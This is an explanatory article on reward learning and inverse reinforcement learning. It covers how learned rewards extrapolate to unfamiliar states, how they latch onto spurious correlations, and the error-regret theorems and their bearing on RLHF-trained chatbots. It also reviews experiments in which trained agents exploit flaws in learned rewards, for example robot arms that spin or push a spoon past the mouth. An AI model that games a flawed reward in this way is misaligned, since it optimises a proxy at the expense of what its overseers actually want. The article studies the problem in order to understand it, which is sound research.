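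This is consistent with the guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues give for their method. Once the feature counts match, the learner's policy earns the same true return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are, because the true return is those weights multiplied by the counts. The hazard count is 0 for both the learner and the demonstrator, so even a true weight of −10 contributes nothing. In a new layout where the agent might enter a hazard, the count could be nonzero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

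### What a neural network adds

A neural network has no separate weight for each feature, so its values for unfamiliar states do not simply stay where they started. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed that the gradient splits into two factors:

(visits in the demonstrations − expected visits under the current policy) × (change in the state's reward when a network parameter changes).

The learner computes this for every state and adds up the results. A state that neither the demonstrator nor the policy visits contributes nothing to the sum. But the rewards of all states depend on the same parameters, so every update that fits the familiar states also changes the rewards of unfamiliar ones as a by-product.

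To generalise, a learned reward has to carry over from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the aim as giving similar rewards to states with similar features, but it is hard to decide which similarities matter. In the bag-packing example of Amin and colleagues, a vision model may rate a paintbrush as most similar to a dish scrubber because they look alike, and a language model may match it with a toothbrush because of the shared word "brush", when the modelling clay is also an art supply.

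Suppose a network learns to reward terrain from its brightness. The demonstrations cover tracks with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, and the drivers prefer the lighter ones, so the network learns the reward 10 × (brightness − 0.5), which runs from −1 to 1 on these tracks. Snow has a brightness of 1. The demonstrations don't show whether the drivers like snow, so its reward depends on how the network extrapolates. If the network extends the line, snow gets a reward of 5, five times as much as the best track in the data. If the network outputs its average reward instead, snow gets about 0.

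Outside their training data, networks can continue in a straight line or fall back to an average. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) predicts straight-line behaviour in networks whose output is an unbounded number and which have no normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a fixed range. The fallback to an average is the main finding of Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved closer to a constant, which was roughly the best single prediction possible without seeing the input.

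Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals than familiar ones in the later layers of the network. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input. Together, the biases tend to produce the best constant prediction. The researchers also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

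Amin and colleagues describe the reward of a new state as arbitrary. If Kang and colleagues are right, an engineer might still be able to predict that reward from the architecture and the training data, but the agent couldn't use it to learn what the demonstrator wants.

Whether it is safe to predict an average depends on the data being averaged. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, the network predicted a reward of +1 for choosing the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction for choosing any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on constants will abstain. It does so because the training data contain many penalties. Expert demonstrations consist mostly of good states, so an average over them would give a hazard about the same reward as ordinary ground. According to *Exactness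 at Inference*, a plausible middling value is in some respects more dangerous than an extreme one, because people are less likely to suspect it.

These findings concern networks trained on known answers. IRL trains its reward networks without known rewards, using only the difference between how often the expert and the learned policy visit each state, so the networks' outputs may not approach the same constant.

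Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) provide some direct evidence from IRL in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*. They trained a network on 25,000 driving demonstrations by 13 people in Milton Keynes. The network turned a laser scan of the vehicle's surroundings into a map of rewards that a planner could use to choose a path.

The maps showed false obstacles beginning about 13 metres from the vehicle, the length of the demonstration trajectories. In training, only the planner went beyond that distance, so the demonstrators' visits minus the planner's were negative there and the reward fell. The same subtraction is consistent with *BC-IRL*'s description of rewards that are high only near the demonstrated states.

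The network received no training signal for terrain that neither the drivers nor the planner reached. It had to generalise to these areas from similar terrain, and Wulfmeier and colleagues report noisy reward maps with artefacts there. Generalising was harder far from the car, because the laser points are more spread out and the same kind of ground looks different.

They then pretrained the network to reproduce a hand-written cost map, which supplies a target for every cell, before training it with IRL. The resulting maps had fewer artefacts and sharper obstacle boundaries. This supports their explanation, but they compared the maps by eye, and the hand-written map also gave the network information about what counts as an obstacle.

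### What a missing penalty costs

An unknown reward does harm only if it changes what the agent does. In the corridor's hazard test, a robot with a hazard weight of 0 still walks right, because the coin is there and it has nothing to gain on the left. The robot does worse when the hazard lies on an attractive route.

Suppose two routes lead to a coin with a reward of 1, and each step gives a reward of −0.1. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses a hazard, while the other takes 8 steps and avoids it. The true reward for entering the hazard is −10. The learner has the correct rewards for the coin and each step, but its training trajectories contained no hazard, so its hazard weight is 0.

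| Route | Steps | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazard | 4 | 0.6 | −9.4 |
| Around the hazard | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent takes the short route because it appears to be 0.4 better, and loses 9.6 in true return. Better planning would not help, because the short route is the best one under the learned reward. More demonstrations without a hazard would not help either, because they would leave the weight at 0.

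The learned weight would not have to be accurate to keep the agent out of the hazard, because any weight below −0.4 sends it the long way round. But nothing in training pushes the weight below that threshold. If the learner had drawn its initial weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and used no regularisation, the agent would cross the hazard in about 66% of training runs. Entering a dangerous cell by mistake would lose far more reward here (9.6) than needlessly avoiding a harmless one (0.4).

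### How an agent gets to unfamiliar states

In the hazard example, the state was unfamiliar because the environment had changed. An agent can also reach unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment by optimising the learned reward. This happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on frozen Atari rewards and the agents found behaviour that the rewards overvalued.

*CLARE* (2023) presents a method for the same problem in offline IRL, where the learner cannot add to its dataset. It calls the problem reward extrapolation error and attributes it to covariate shift, a change in the states that occur.

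Two actions are enough to show how optimisation can produce a large loss from a small error. An agent repeatedly chooses between A and B. Action A makes up 99% of the training data, and both its true and its learned reward are 1. Action B makes up 1%. Its true reward is 0 but its learned reward is 2. The average absolute error is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

A test on held-out data with the same mix of actions would also give an error of 0.02, which is small when true rewards run from 0 to 1. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses B, so it earns 0 at every step when it could have earned 1.

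B's error counts for only 1% in the data, but once the policy has switched to B, the error applies to everything the policy does.

If the learned reward has an average error below 0.01, the agent will choose A. For B to look at least as good as A, the errors in their learned rewards must add up to at least 1. This raises the average error least when all of the error is on B, where it adds 0.01. If B made up one part in a million of the data, the average error would have to be below 0.000001 to guarantee that the agent chooses A.

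### When a low error guarantees low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into theorems in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They define an error-regret mismatch as a case where the learned reward has low error on the training distribution but the resulting policy has high regret. Lukas Fluri summarizes the definitions and theorems on the forum LessWrong.

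In the theorems, the expected error is the average of |learned reward − true reward| over the data distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is divided by the gap between the best policy and the worst, so it runs from 0 to 1. For a given error ε and regret L, D is *safe* if every reward with an expected error of at most ε yields only policies with a regret below L. D is unsafe if even one such reward yields a policy with a regret of L or more, however unlikely a learner is to produce that reward.

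The positive result requires D to give every state-action pair positive probability. Then, for any L above 0, D is safe if the average error is small enough. This is because as the average error shrinks towards 0, the error in each state must shrink too, until the learned and true rewards agree closely enough on which policies are good.

Fluri and colleagues also calculate an error that is small enough. D is safe whenever

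ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of policy returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest state-action pair) × L.

In the two-action example, treated as an endless series of choices, (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges is 1. The rarest action has probability 0.01, so with L = 1 the formula gives about 0.007. The direct calculation gave 0.01, which is larger by a factor of √2. The paper proves that the bound is tight up to that factor.

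The formula is hard to satisfy because the rarest pair of state and action can have a very low probability. With a million pairs, that probability is at most one in a million, and the formula then requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward range to keep regret below 10%. The limit is far lower for a robot with a camera, which has vastly more than a million possible states.

With ε and L fixed in advance, the negative result shows that a data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a share ε of D. To see why, suppose the learned reward matches the true reward except on those pairs, where it equals the true reward's maximum or is slightly above it. The two rewards differ on less than a share ε of the data, so the expected error can stay within ε. Under the learned reward, the bad policy collects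 the highest possible reward at every step and is therefore optimal. In the two-action example, this policy is "always choose B", and its share of the data is 1%.

Sometimes no dataset is safe. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies that have no state-action pair in common. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. Collecting more data about that policy lowers the shares of the others. More generally, Fluri and colleagues show that every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε such policies.

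This requires many actions, because policies that start in the same state can be completely separate only if their first actions differ. The corridor has only two actions, so the result does not apply there for any reasonable ε. Fluri argues that it may apply to chatbots, which can phrase a harmful answer in many styles, each rare in the training data.

For agents that simply maximise the learned reward, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. Calculating these inequalities requires the true reward and the transition dynamics, so this test is useful for small examples and for theory.

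### Penalising departure from a reference policy

A common precaution is to keep the new policy close to a reference policy, usually the one that generated the training data. The agent maximises the learned reward minus λ times a penalty for departing from the reference, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

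(its probability under the reference policy) × e^(learned reward / λ).

If the reference policy in the two-action example chooses B 1% of the time, as in the data, then with λ = 1 the new policy chooses B only 2.7% of the time, so the penalty prevents almost all of the loss. With λ = 0.1, the new policy chooses B more than 99% of the time, and the penalty has almost no effect.

A large enough error in the learned reward can overcome even a strong penalty. With λ = 1, the learned reward of B would have to be about 10.2 for the policy to choose B 99% of the time, which makes the average error 0.10. If B instead had a probability of one in a million, its learned reward would have to be about 19.4, but the average error would be only 0.00002. The penalty for choosing an action grows logarithmically as the action becomes rarer, while the action's share of the data shrinks in direct proportion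 to its probability. For sufficiently rare actions, the average error needed to overcome the penalty is therefore tiny.

The theorems for penalised policies follow the same pattern. The positive results again require data that cover every state-action pair. They also assume that the penalty is smallest for the reference policy and that the reference policy is not already the best policy under the true reward and the penalty. A small enough error then guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, which is the starting point of training.

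Even with the penalty, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to the states and actions of some deterministic policy that is the worst possible one under the true reward. How low depends on the environment, the penalty and its strength.

A separate theorem covers RLHF with its usual KL penalty, where a system chooses one response to each prompt. The theorem applies when the reference policy gives every response some probability, and every prompt has at least one response with a low true reward that the policy is sufficiently unlikely to choose. Data generated by the reference policy are then unsafe, whatever the mix of prompts. Fluri expects language models to meet these conditions because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

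### How much the worst case matters in practice

These theorems prove that a reward can have low error and still be harmful, but they don't establish how often a learner will produce such a reward. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that it is not yet known how many of the errors seen in practice arise this way. He calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not yet mature enough for high-stakes use.

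Random errors in a learned reward may be more likely to mislead an agent than they seem, because the agent searches for the highest reward. Suppose 100 rare actions together make up 1% of the data. Each has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Any one of them has only a 2.3% chance of appearing better than action A, which is correctly worth 1. If the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one does, yet the average error over the data would typically be only about 0.004.

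Real networks may not make independent errors. If predictions for unfamiliar inputs drift towards the average of the training data, as Kang and colleagues found, they will not exceed the best familiar reward. In the two-action example, the average true reward in the data is 0.99, so if the network predicted this value for B, the agent would still choose A. But Kang and colleagues measured the trend over whole datasets of unfamiliar inputs, and a single exception is enough to mislead an agent. Because the agent searches for inputs with unusually high predictions, the inputs it finds may be more like the adversarial ones, for which the drift failed. Even a prediction equal to the average would lead the agent to choose an unfamiliar state when the familiar alternatives are worse than average, as the longer route around a hazard might be.

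In McKinney and colleagues' larger grid, spuriously high rewards ruined some new policies. Averaging five networks fixed this, as we would expect if the networks' errors were largely independent. In the Atari study, however, most of the frozen rewards did not cause such a collapse.

The theorems also assume that the learned reward closely matches the true reward on a fixed distribution of data, which fits some kinds of reward learning better than others. Fluri and colleagues show that the negative results extend to many common training objectives, including preference-based ones. Expert demonstrations usually fail the condition for the positive results, because an expert leaves many actions untried. The same is true of any dataset collected before a new kind of object appeared in the environment.

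However, the gradient in maximum-entropy IRL also depends on how often the current policy visits each state. If the learned reward of a state is too high, the policy visits it more often than the demonstrator did, which makes the gradient for that reward negative and lowers it. This correction works only for states the policy can reach during training, and it stops when engineers freeze the reward and give it to a new agent or move the agent to a new environment.

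## Why does a learned reward rely on spurious correlations?

In the corridor, maximum-entropy IRL raised the weights on the coin and the right-hand end together, because every demonstration reached both at once. It left the hazard weight at 0.

These demonstrations determine only the total value of the two features. If reaching the coin at the right-hand end is worth 1, the coin and the end could have any values that add up to 1, even −5 for the coin and 6 for the end. All of these rewards produce the same behaviour in the training layout, so the demonstrations can't determine which one is learned. In gradient descent, that depends on the size of the features.

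### How gradient descent divides the credit

So far, each feature in the corridor has equalled 1 when present. But a designer can measure a feature in any units, and a neural network learns features whose scale nobody chose. Suppose the coin feature still equals 1 when the robot reaches the coin, but the right-end feature equals 2 when the robot reaches the right end.

If the current policy walks right with probability p, the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts are now

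1 × (1 − p) for the coin and 2 × (1 − p) for the right-hand end.

The end's weight therefore grows twice as fast as the coin's throughout training. If both start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1:2.

A feature contributes its weight times its size to the reward. If the coin has weight c and the end has weight 2c, the coin contributes c × 1 and the end contributes 2c × 2, a ratio of 1:4. The end's larger size counts twice, because it makes the weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. If we scale the reward so that the two contributions sum to 1, then c + 4c = 1 and c = 0.2.

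In the moved-coin test, the agent has to choose between the two ends:

| Destination | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left end, with the coin | 0.2 | 1 |
| Right end, without the coin | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent walks right instead of collecting the coin, so it gets none of the available true return. The learned reward assigns the coin some value, but too little to change the agent's choice.

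Regularisation does not favour the coin either. A penalty on squared weights selects the same split of 0.2 and 0.8. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights assigns the whole reward to the end, which is the larger feature, because a weight of 0.5 on it produces the same reward as a weight of 1 on the coin. If the coin had happened to be the larger feature, the robot would have learned to go to it.

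More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because each one changes the two weights in the same 1:2 ratio. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, notes that the game can generate arbitrarily many levels. This helps test whether an agent has memorised its training levels. But if the coin is always at the far end, a million levels provide no more evidence about the coin's separate value than one does.

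A single demonstration with the coin on the left does contain such evidence. With weights of 0.2 on the coin and 0.4 on the right-hand end, the model assigns only a 35% probability to the demonstrator walking left to the coin. When the demonstrator does so, the gradient is 0.65 for the coin and −1.29 for the right-hand end, so the update raises the coin's weight and lowers the other.

One such demonstration in a hundred may still not be enough in practice. A reward that relies on the right-hand end fits the other 99, which dominate the gradient early in training. The exception has little influence until the learner has fitted the rest closely. If training stops before then, the learned reward still relies on the right-hand end instead of the coin.

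### Causal confusion

Research on behaviour cloning had already described this problem, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called causal confusion in 2019. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) summarises de Haan and colleagues' finding as a policy performing worse when it receives more information.

For example, a learner that sees only the road has to work out from the traffic when to brake. If it also sees the dashboard brake light, it can predict braking almost perfectly from the light and ignore the traffic. Its prediction error falls, but it can no longer drive, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

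A learned reward that relies on a spurious cue can do more damage than a cloned policy that relies on one, because an agent trained on the reward tries to make the cue appear, while the cloned policy only reacts when the cue is present. If the reward is for braking while the brake light is on, the agent can collect it by never releasing the brake.

Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for this combination of low test error and a poor policy, and they describe two ways for it to happen. The reward may depend on a distractor, a feature that has no effect on the true reward but correlates with one that does. Or it may use the right feature in the wrong way, through a relationship that holds only in the training data. (They distinguish both from goal misgeneralisation, where an agent trained on the true reward still learns the wrong goal, as has happened in CoinRun.)

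### Robots that spin, overshoot and flail

Tien and colleagues' main experiments use three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

To produce training data, they trained an expert on the true reward and then replaced some of its actions with random ones. The probability of a random action ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the trajectories ran from expert to entirely random. A program with access to the true reward labelled the better trajectory in every possible pair. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which make 52,326 pairs. A neural network learned a reward from the pairs, and a new policy trained on that reward for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs:

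| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did: 45 against 3 in Reacher, 277 against 124 in Feeding, and 17 against 10 in Itch Scratching. The agents had successfully optimized the learned reward, so failed reinforcement learning does not explain these results.

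The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah. With the largest dataset, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it at 191 and the policy trained on the true reward at 816, so the learned reward was roughly right and the policy training had failed. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of HalfCheetah's true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

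In Reacher, the true reward depends on the distance between fingertip and target and on the force the arm uses. The reward network received 13 numbers, 8 of which were distractors, including the angular velocities of the two joints. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin very fast.

In the training data, angular velocity was slightly correlated with true reward, and the network learned a small positive effect for it. A small effect can dominate the learned reward if the agent can increase the feature far enough. Suppose the learned reward rises by 0.01 for each unit of angular velocity. If angular velocity never exceeds 5 in the training data, it adds at most 0.05 there, which hardly changes any ranking, but an agent that spins at 200 adds 2 to its reward.

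Tien and colleagues confirmed that the spinning took the arm into states absent from the reward's training data. The network correctly scored an arm that only folds below one that reaches the target, but it scored an arm that folds and spins above both.

Removing distractors from the network's inputs improved Reacher performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose slightly, so the data contained some evidence against the distractors that the network had not fully used.

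Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the fault there lay in a feature that does matter. The true reward falls with the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side of the mouth the spoon is on. The learned reward depended instead on the signed difference between their positions. Let d be the spoon's position along the line through the head, with d negative in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and positive behind it. The two versions are then

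true: −|d|, learned: d.

At d = −0.3, in front of the face, the true and learned rewards are both −0.3. At d = 0.2, behind the mouth, the true reward is −0.2, but the learned reward is 0.2, which is higher than the learned reward for feeding the person. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where the two formulas agree, so the agent learned to push the spoon towards the head and past it.

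Here there was one relevant feature, and the data covered mostly one side of it, so deleting irrelevant inputs could not have prevented the problem. This differs from the coin example, where two separate features coincided.

The reward learned for Itch Scratching had the same fault with a signed difference, and it also put spurious weights on two of the robot's joints. The agent kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. Tien and colleagues could not fix this by adding data, enlarging the network, using perfect labels or removing distractors.

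The difficulty seems to come from how a scratch is defined. The tool must touch the arm at least a minimum distance from its previous contact, without pressing too hard. The network's inputs contained enough information to identify a scratch, but no single input recorded whether one had just occurred. When the experimenters added such an input, performance rose sharply. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network more readily learns correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory than a rule that combines many variables, each relevant only some of the time.

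They also conclude that performance stays very low at every dataset size, but in Feeding the success rate rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Random actions in Feeding presumably sent the spoon behind the head now and then, so a larger dataset would contain more trajectories in which the two formulas disagree, unlike in the corridor, where extra demonstrations are copies of the first. More data made little difference in the other two tasks, where the success rate never exceeded 10%.

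### Why held-out accuracy stayed high

The held-out pairs had the same correlations as the training pairs. Few of their trajectories moved the spoon behind the head, and none included an agent deliberately spinning to get reward.

Many of the comparisons were also easy. Tien and colleagues tested each reward on all 1,770 pairs from 60 trajectories. Suppose each of the six levels of randomness supplied ten trajectories, and more randomness always meant a lower return. Then 1,500 of the pairs would compare different levels. A reward that detected only random movement would rank all of those correctly, along with about half of the other 270 by chance, for an accuracy of 92%. That is about the accuracy of the Itch Scratching reward, whose policy almost never scratched an itch. Real returns follow the level of randomness less closely, but the calculation shows that a reward can score highly while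 capturing very little about the task.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. It depends only on which trajectory in each pair has the higher total reward, so a small spurious bonus for speed lowers accuracy only if it reverses a ranking. But the policy can increase its speed until the bonus outweighs the rest of the reward.

The result was worst in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently. With the medium-sized dataset, the learned reward ordered 93.7% of held-out pairs correctly. But the policy trained on it had a true return of about −6,270, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

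### Noisy labels, hidden features and larger networks

Every label in the main experiments was correct. Tien and colleagues then simulated four kinds of imperfect user. The first chose between trajectories according to Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one. The second gave earlier moments slightly less weight, the third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and the fourth mislabelled 10% of pairs at random.

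Noise sharply reduced the policies' performance while test accuracy stayed high. For the Bradley-Terry user and the user who skipped poor pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

The Bradley-Terry user mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. These errors fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal returns, because that user rarely gets an obvious comparison wrong. This may be why so few errors did so much damage. A reward that relies on a close substitute for the right feature will agree with the true reward on obvious pairs, so pairs with nearly equal returns provide the best evidence for distinguishing the two rewards. The experiments did not test this explanation.

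Noisy labels can make a learned reward look better on its training data. In Feeding, the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on those data was 0.136 with noisy labels and 0.165 with perfect ones. On the states that agents visited while training on the rewards, the distance was 0.164 with noisy labels and 0.130 with perfect ones. These differences are modest, but an experimenter who compared the rewards only on the training data would have picked the wrong one.

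Tien and colleagues also report that noise drives the new policy further from the training data. Their measure of this shift was higher with noise in most comparisons, and rose the most in Feeding with distractors, from 4.7 to 13.2. In Reacher with the large dataset, however, it was slightly lower with noise (6.7) than without (7.4).

Hiding a relevant feature had an even clearer effect. In one version of Feeding, the reward network could not observe what happened to the food. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward network could observe everything. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main comparison, probably because this run used a larger reward network.)

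A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the robot can feed someone without that information if the reward it trains on accounts for the food. The reward network needed the information because the labels depended on it. With the food hidden, the network gave too much weight to the spoon's position and also rewarded irrelevant joint movements. In this case, comparing the learned reward with the true reward would have revealed the fault even on the training data, where the EPIC distance was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with it visible.

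The effect of network size was inconsistent. Performance in Feeding improved steadily with larger networks, but only on the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance on the largest dataset rose at first as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network, and on the small datasets larger networks tended to do worse. In one comparison, the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training states (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states the agent later visited (0.707 against 0.598).

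Tien and colleagues tried two repairs, and neither worked. They subtracted a penalty for leaving the training data, estimated by a separate network, but the agents exploited errors in the penalty too and did even worse. They also retrained the reward for 50 rounds on new comparisons that included the latest policy's behaviour, but performance remained poor even though test error stayed very low. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, similar feedback did correct errors that agents had begun to exploit, so its success may depend on the task or on how many comparisons each round adds.

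### Rankings and elapsed time

T-REX, the ranking method that Makiievskyi and colleagues applied to video games, can pick up a spurious feature as simple as the time on the clock. Its training signal is a loss, a number that the learner tries to make small. As *TROFI* (2025), a paper on a later method that uses T-REX, writes it out, the loss for one pair of trajectories is

−log P,

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the better trajectory, calculated from the learned rewards instead of the true ones. If the better trajectory's learned total is one point higher than the other's, the loss is 0.31. If it is one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

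If the reward is a weighted sum of features, reducing this loss changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − P) × (feature's count in the better trajectory − its count in the worse one).

This closely resembles the gradient for maximum-entropy IRL, except that the comparison is with a worse trajectory instead of the current policy. Any feature that is more common in the better trajectories gains weight, whether or not it made them better.

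In practice, T-REX trains on short snippets of trajectories. A snippet inherits the rank of the trajectory it came from, even if nothing good happened in it. Makiievskyi and colleagues note that using snippets yields many more training examples from a few demonstrations but makes the labels less accurate.

Elapsed time can also be an excellent predictor of which snippet came from the better player. Suppose a weak player survives for 100 steps and a strong one for 300, and the learner compares snippets of 50 steps. The weak player's snippet must start by step 50, but the strong player's can start as late as step 250. If the starting points are random, the strong player's snippet starts later 90% of the time. A reward that rises with time would therefore order 90% of the pairs correctly without any information about the game.

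Makiievskyi and colleagues saw this pattern in their learned rewards. They used four games from the Procgen benchmark: CoinRun; Fruitbot, where the player eats fruit and avoids other food; Starpilot, a shooting game; and Bigfish, where a fish grows by eating others. For each demonstration of a game, they used a different level and randomly picked a version of an agent saved during its training, so the demonstrations ranged from poor to good.

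From the 1,500 training demonstrations per game, the team drew sets of 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, with five runs at each size. The original T-REX experiments used 12. The team expected larger sets to help the network notice small differences between situations. The correlation between learned and true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative. The draft has placeholders instead of plots and doesn't give results by size, so it is best read as an example of how T-REX can go wrong.

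The network received images of the game but no clock, so it was unclear how it could tell early moments from late ones in levels it had never seen. The team suspected that it used the backgrounds, because Procgen draws them from a fixed set of images. They planned to test this by removing the backgrounds, but the draft doesn't report such a test.

They also began to doubt T-REX itself. When they reread the original T-REX paper, they found little sign that its agents had learned anything beyond surviving longer, which goes along with a higher score in the games that paper used. If they are right, T-REX succeeded in those games because survival was a good enough substitute for score, and it could fail in a game like Fruitbot, where survival isn't.

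*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced T-REX, shows that the method can tolerate imperfect rankings. In one test on simulated walking and running robots, demonstrations were ranked by when an agent had produced them during its training, on the assumption that later attempts were better. In most cases, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on correct rankings.

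This seems to conflict with Tien and colleagues' finding that a few wrong labels did damage. The results may differ because a robot that has to run forward has a simple true reward, which gives a learner fewer ways to misread the rankings. The HalfCheetah reward is similarly simple, and Tien and colleagues' networks learned it roughly correctly.

Makiievskyi and colleagues got much better results when they labelled each snippet by the true reward earned within it instead of by the rank of its whole trajectory. This fits the elapsed-time explanation, because a late snippet in which the player scores nothing is no longer labelled as good. But true-reward labels also give the learner far more accurate information about everything else, so the improvement does not show that elapsed time was the main problem.

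Even with these labels, the predicted reward in Fruitbot rose when the player ate fruit but still did not fall when the player picked up something harmful. The team first attributed this to trained agents avoiding harmful items, which leaves few examples of the penalty in the demonstrations, much as the corridor demonstrations contain no hazards. But the team doubted this explanation because the data included poor players who did incur penalties. Adding more of those players in preliminary runs did not help, and the team had not ruled out a mistake in its code.

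## Are these two causes distinct, and do they explain everything?

The corridor demonstrations settle only one number. The demonstrator always walks right instead of left, and the two walks differ by one coin, one right-hand end and no hazards. The difference between their rewards is therefore

w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 1 + w₃ × 0 = w₁ + w₂,

and this total leaves open both the hazard's weight and the split between the coin and the end. Algebraically, a feature that never appears and two features that always appear together are the same problem, because one equation cannot determine three weights.

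A Bayesian learner would be unsure in both cases. Suppose it starts with an independent normal distribution for each weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then learns that the coin and the right end are together worth 1. Its standard deviation for the hazard's weight stays at 1. For the coin's weight, it falls only to 0.71 if the coin and right-end features both have size 1. If the right-end feature has size 2, as in the coin calculation, the best guess is again 0.8 for the end and 0.2 for the coin, but the learner would give only a 63% probability to the end being worth more.

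The two cases look different when an IRL method returns a single reward instead of a distribution, as most do. The hazard's weight stays at its starting value because no evidence affects it. The weight on the right-hand end grows in response to real evidence that walking right is good, but the learner credits the wrong feature.

If many such rewards were trained from small random starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1, until the coin and the end were together worth 1, half would rate hazards as good and half as bad. But only about one in 2,500 would assign a higher value to the coin than to the end. Anyone who took agreement among the rewards as a sign of reliability would wrongly conclude that the end is worth more than the coin.

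The two causes also involve different test states. A hazard is a feature absent from training, so checking each feature separately would flag it. That check would miss a coin at the left-hand end, which only combines familiar features in a new way. The distinction therefore depends on how the learner represents states. For a network that takes pixels as input, a coin on the left may be as far from the training data as a hazard. If a designer adds a feature for "coin away from the right-hand end", the moved coin also has a feature absent from training.

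The two causes can also combine, as they did in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task. A spurious correlation led the learned reward to favor joint speed, and speeds unlike those in training made joint speed's contribution to the reward large.

### A two-by-two test

An experimenter could separate the causes by independently varying whether the test setting contains features missing from the training trajectories and whether it keeps the correlations that held in them.

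| | Correlation kept | Correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar features | Neither cause predicts a loss | Spurious correlation predicts a loss |
| New features | Unfamiliar states predict a loss | Both predict a loss |

In each cell, the experimenter would measure the loss by relearning, comparing the new policy with one trained on the true reward. The new feature has to lie on an attractive route, or a missing penalty will cause no loss. If the loss in the bottom right-hand cell is larger than the other losses added together, the two causes make each other worse. A loss in the top left-hand cell would point to some other fault.

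None of the experiments described so far tests a learned reward in all four cells. *BC-IRL* comes close to the bottom left-hand cell because it tests rewards in new task settings, but a new setting can also break correlations. It reports more than twice the success rate of baseline IRL methods in the challenging settings. Toyer and colleagues' Colour and Layout variants belong in the top right-hand cell because they rearrange familiar elements, but the experiments tested policies rather than learned rewards.

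*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, does have all four cells, again for a policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems from the DeepMath set, which benefit from running code. They attached an irrelevant cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cues were a made-up web-index label, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags.

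They then gave the model maths problems with and without the cue and counted how often it searched the web, which does not help with maths. Some problems came from DeepMath and others from GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems absent from training. Adding the cue to a maths problem breaks the training correlation. The table gives the percentage of searches:

| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
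|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

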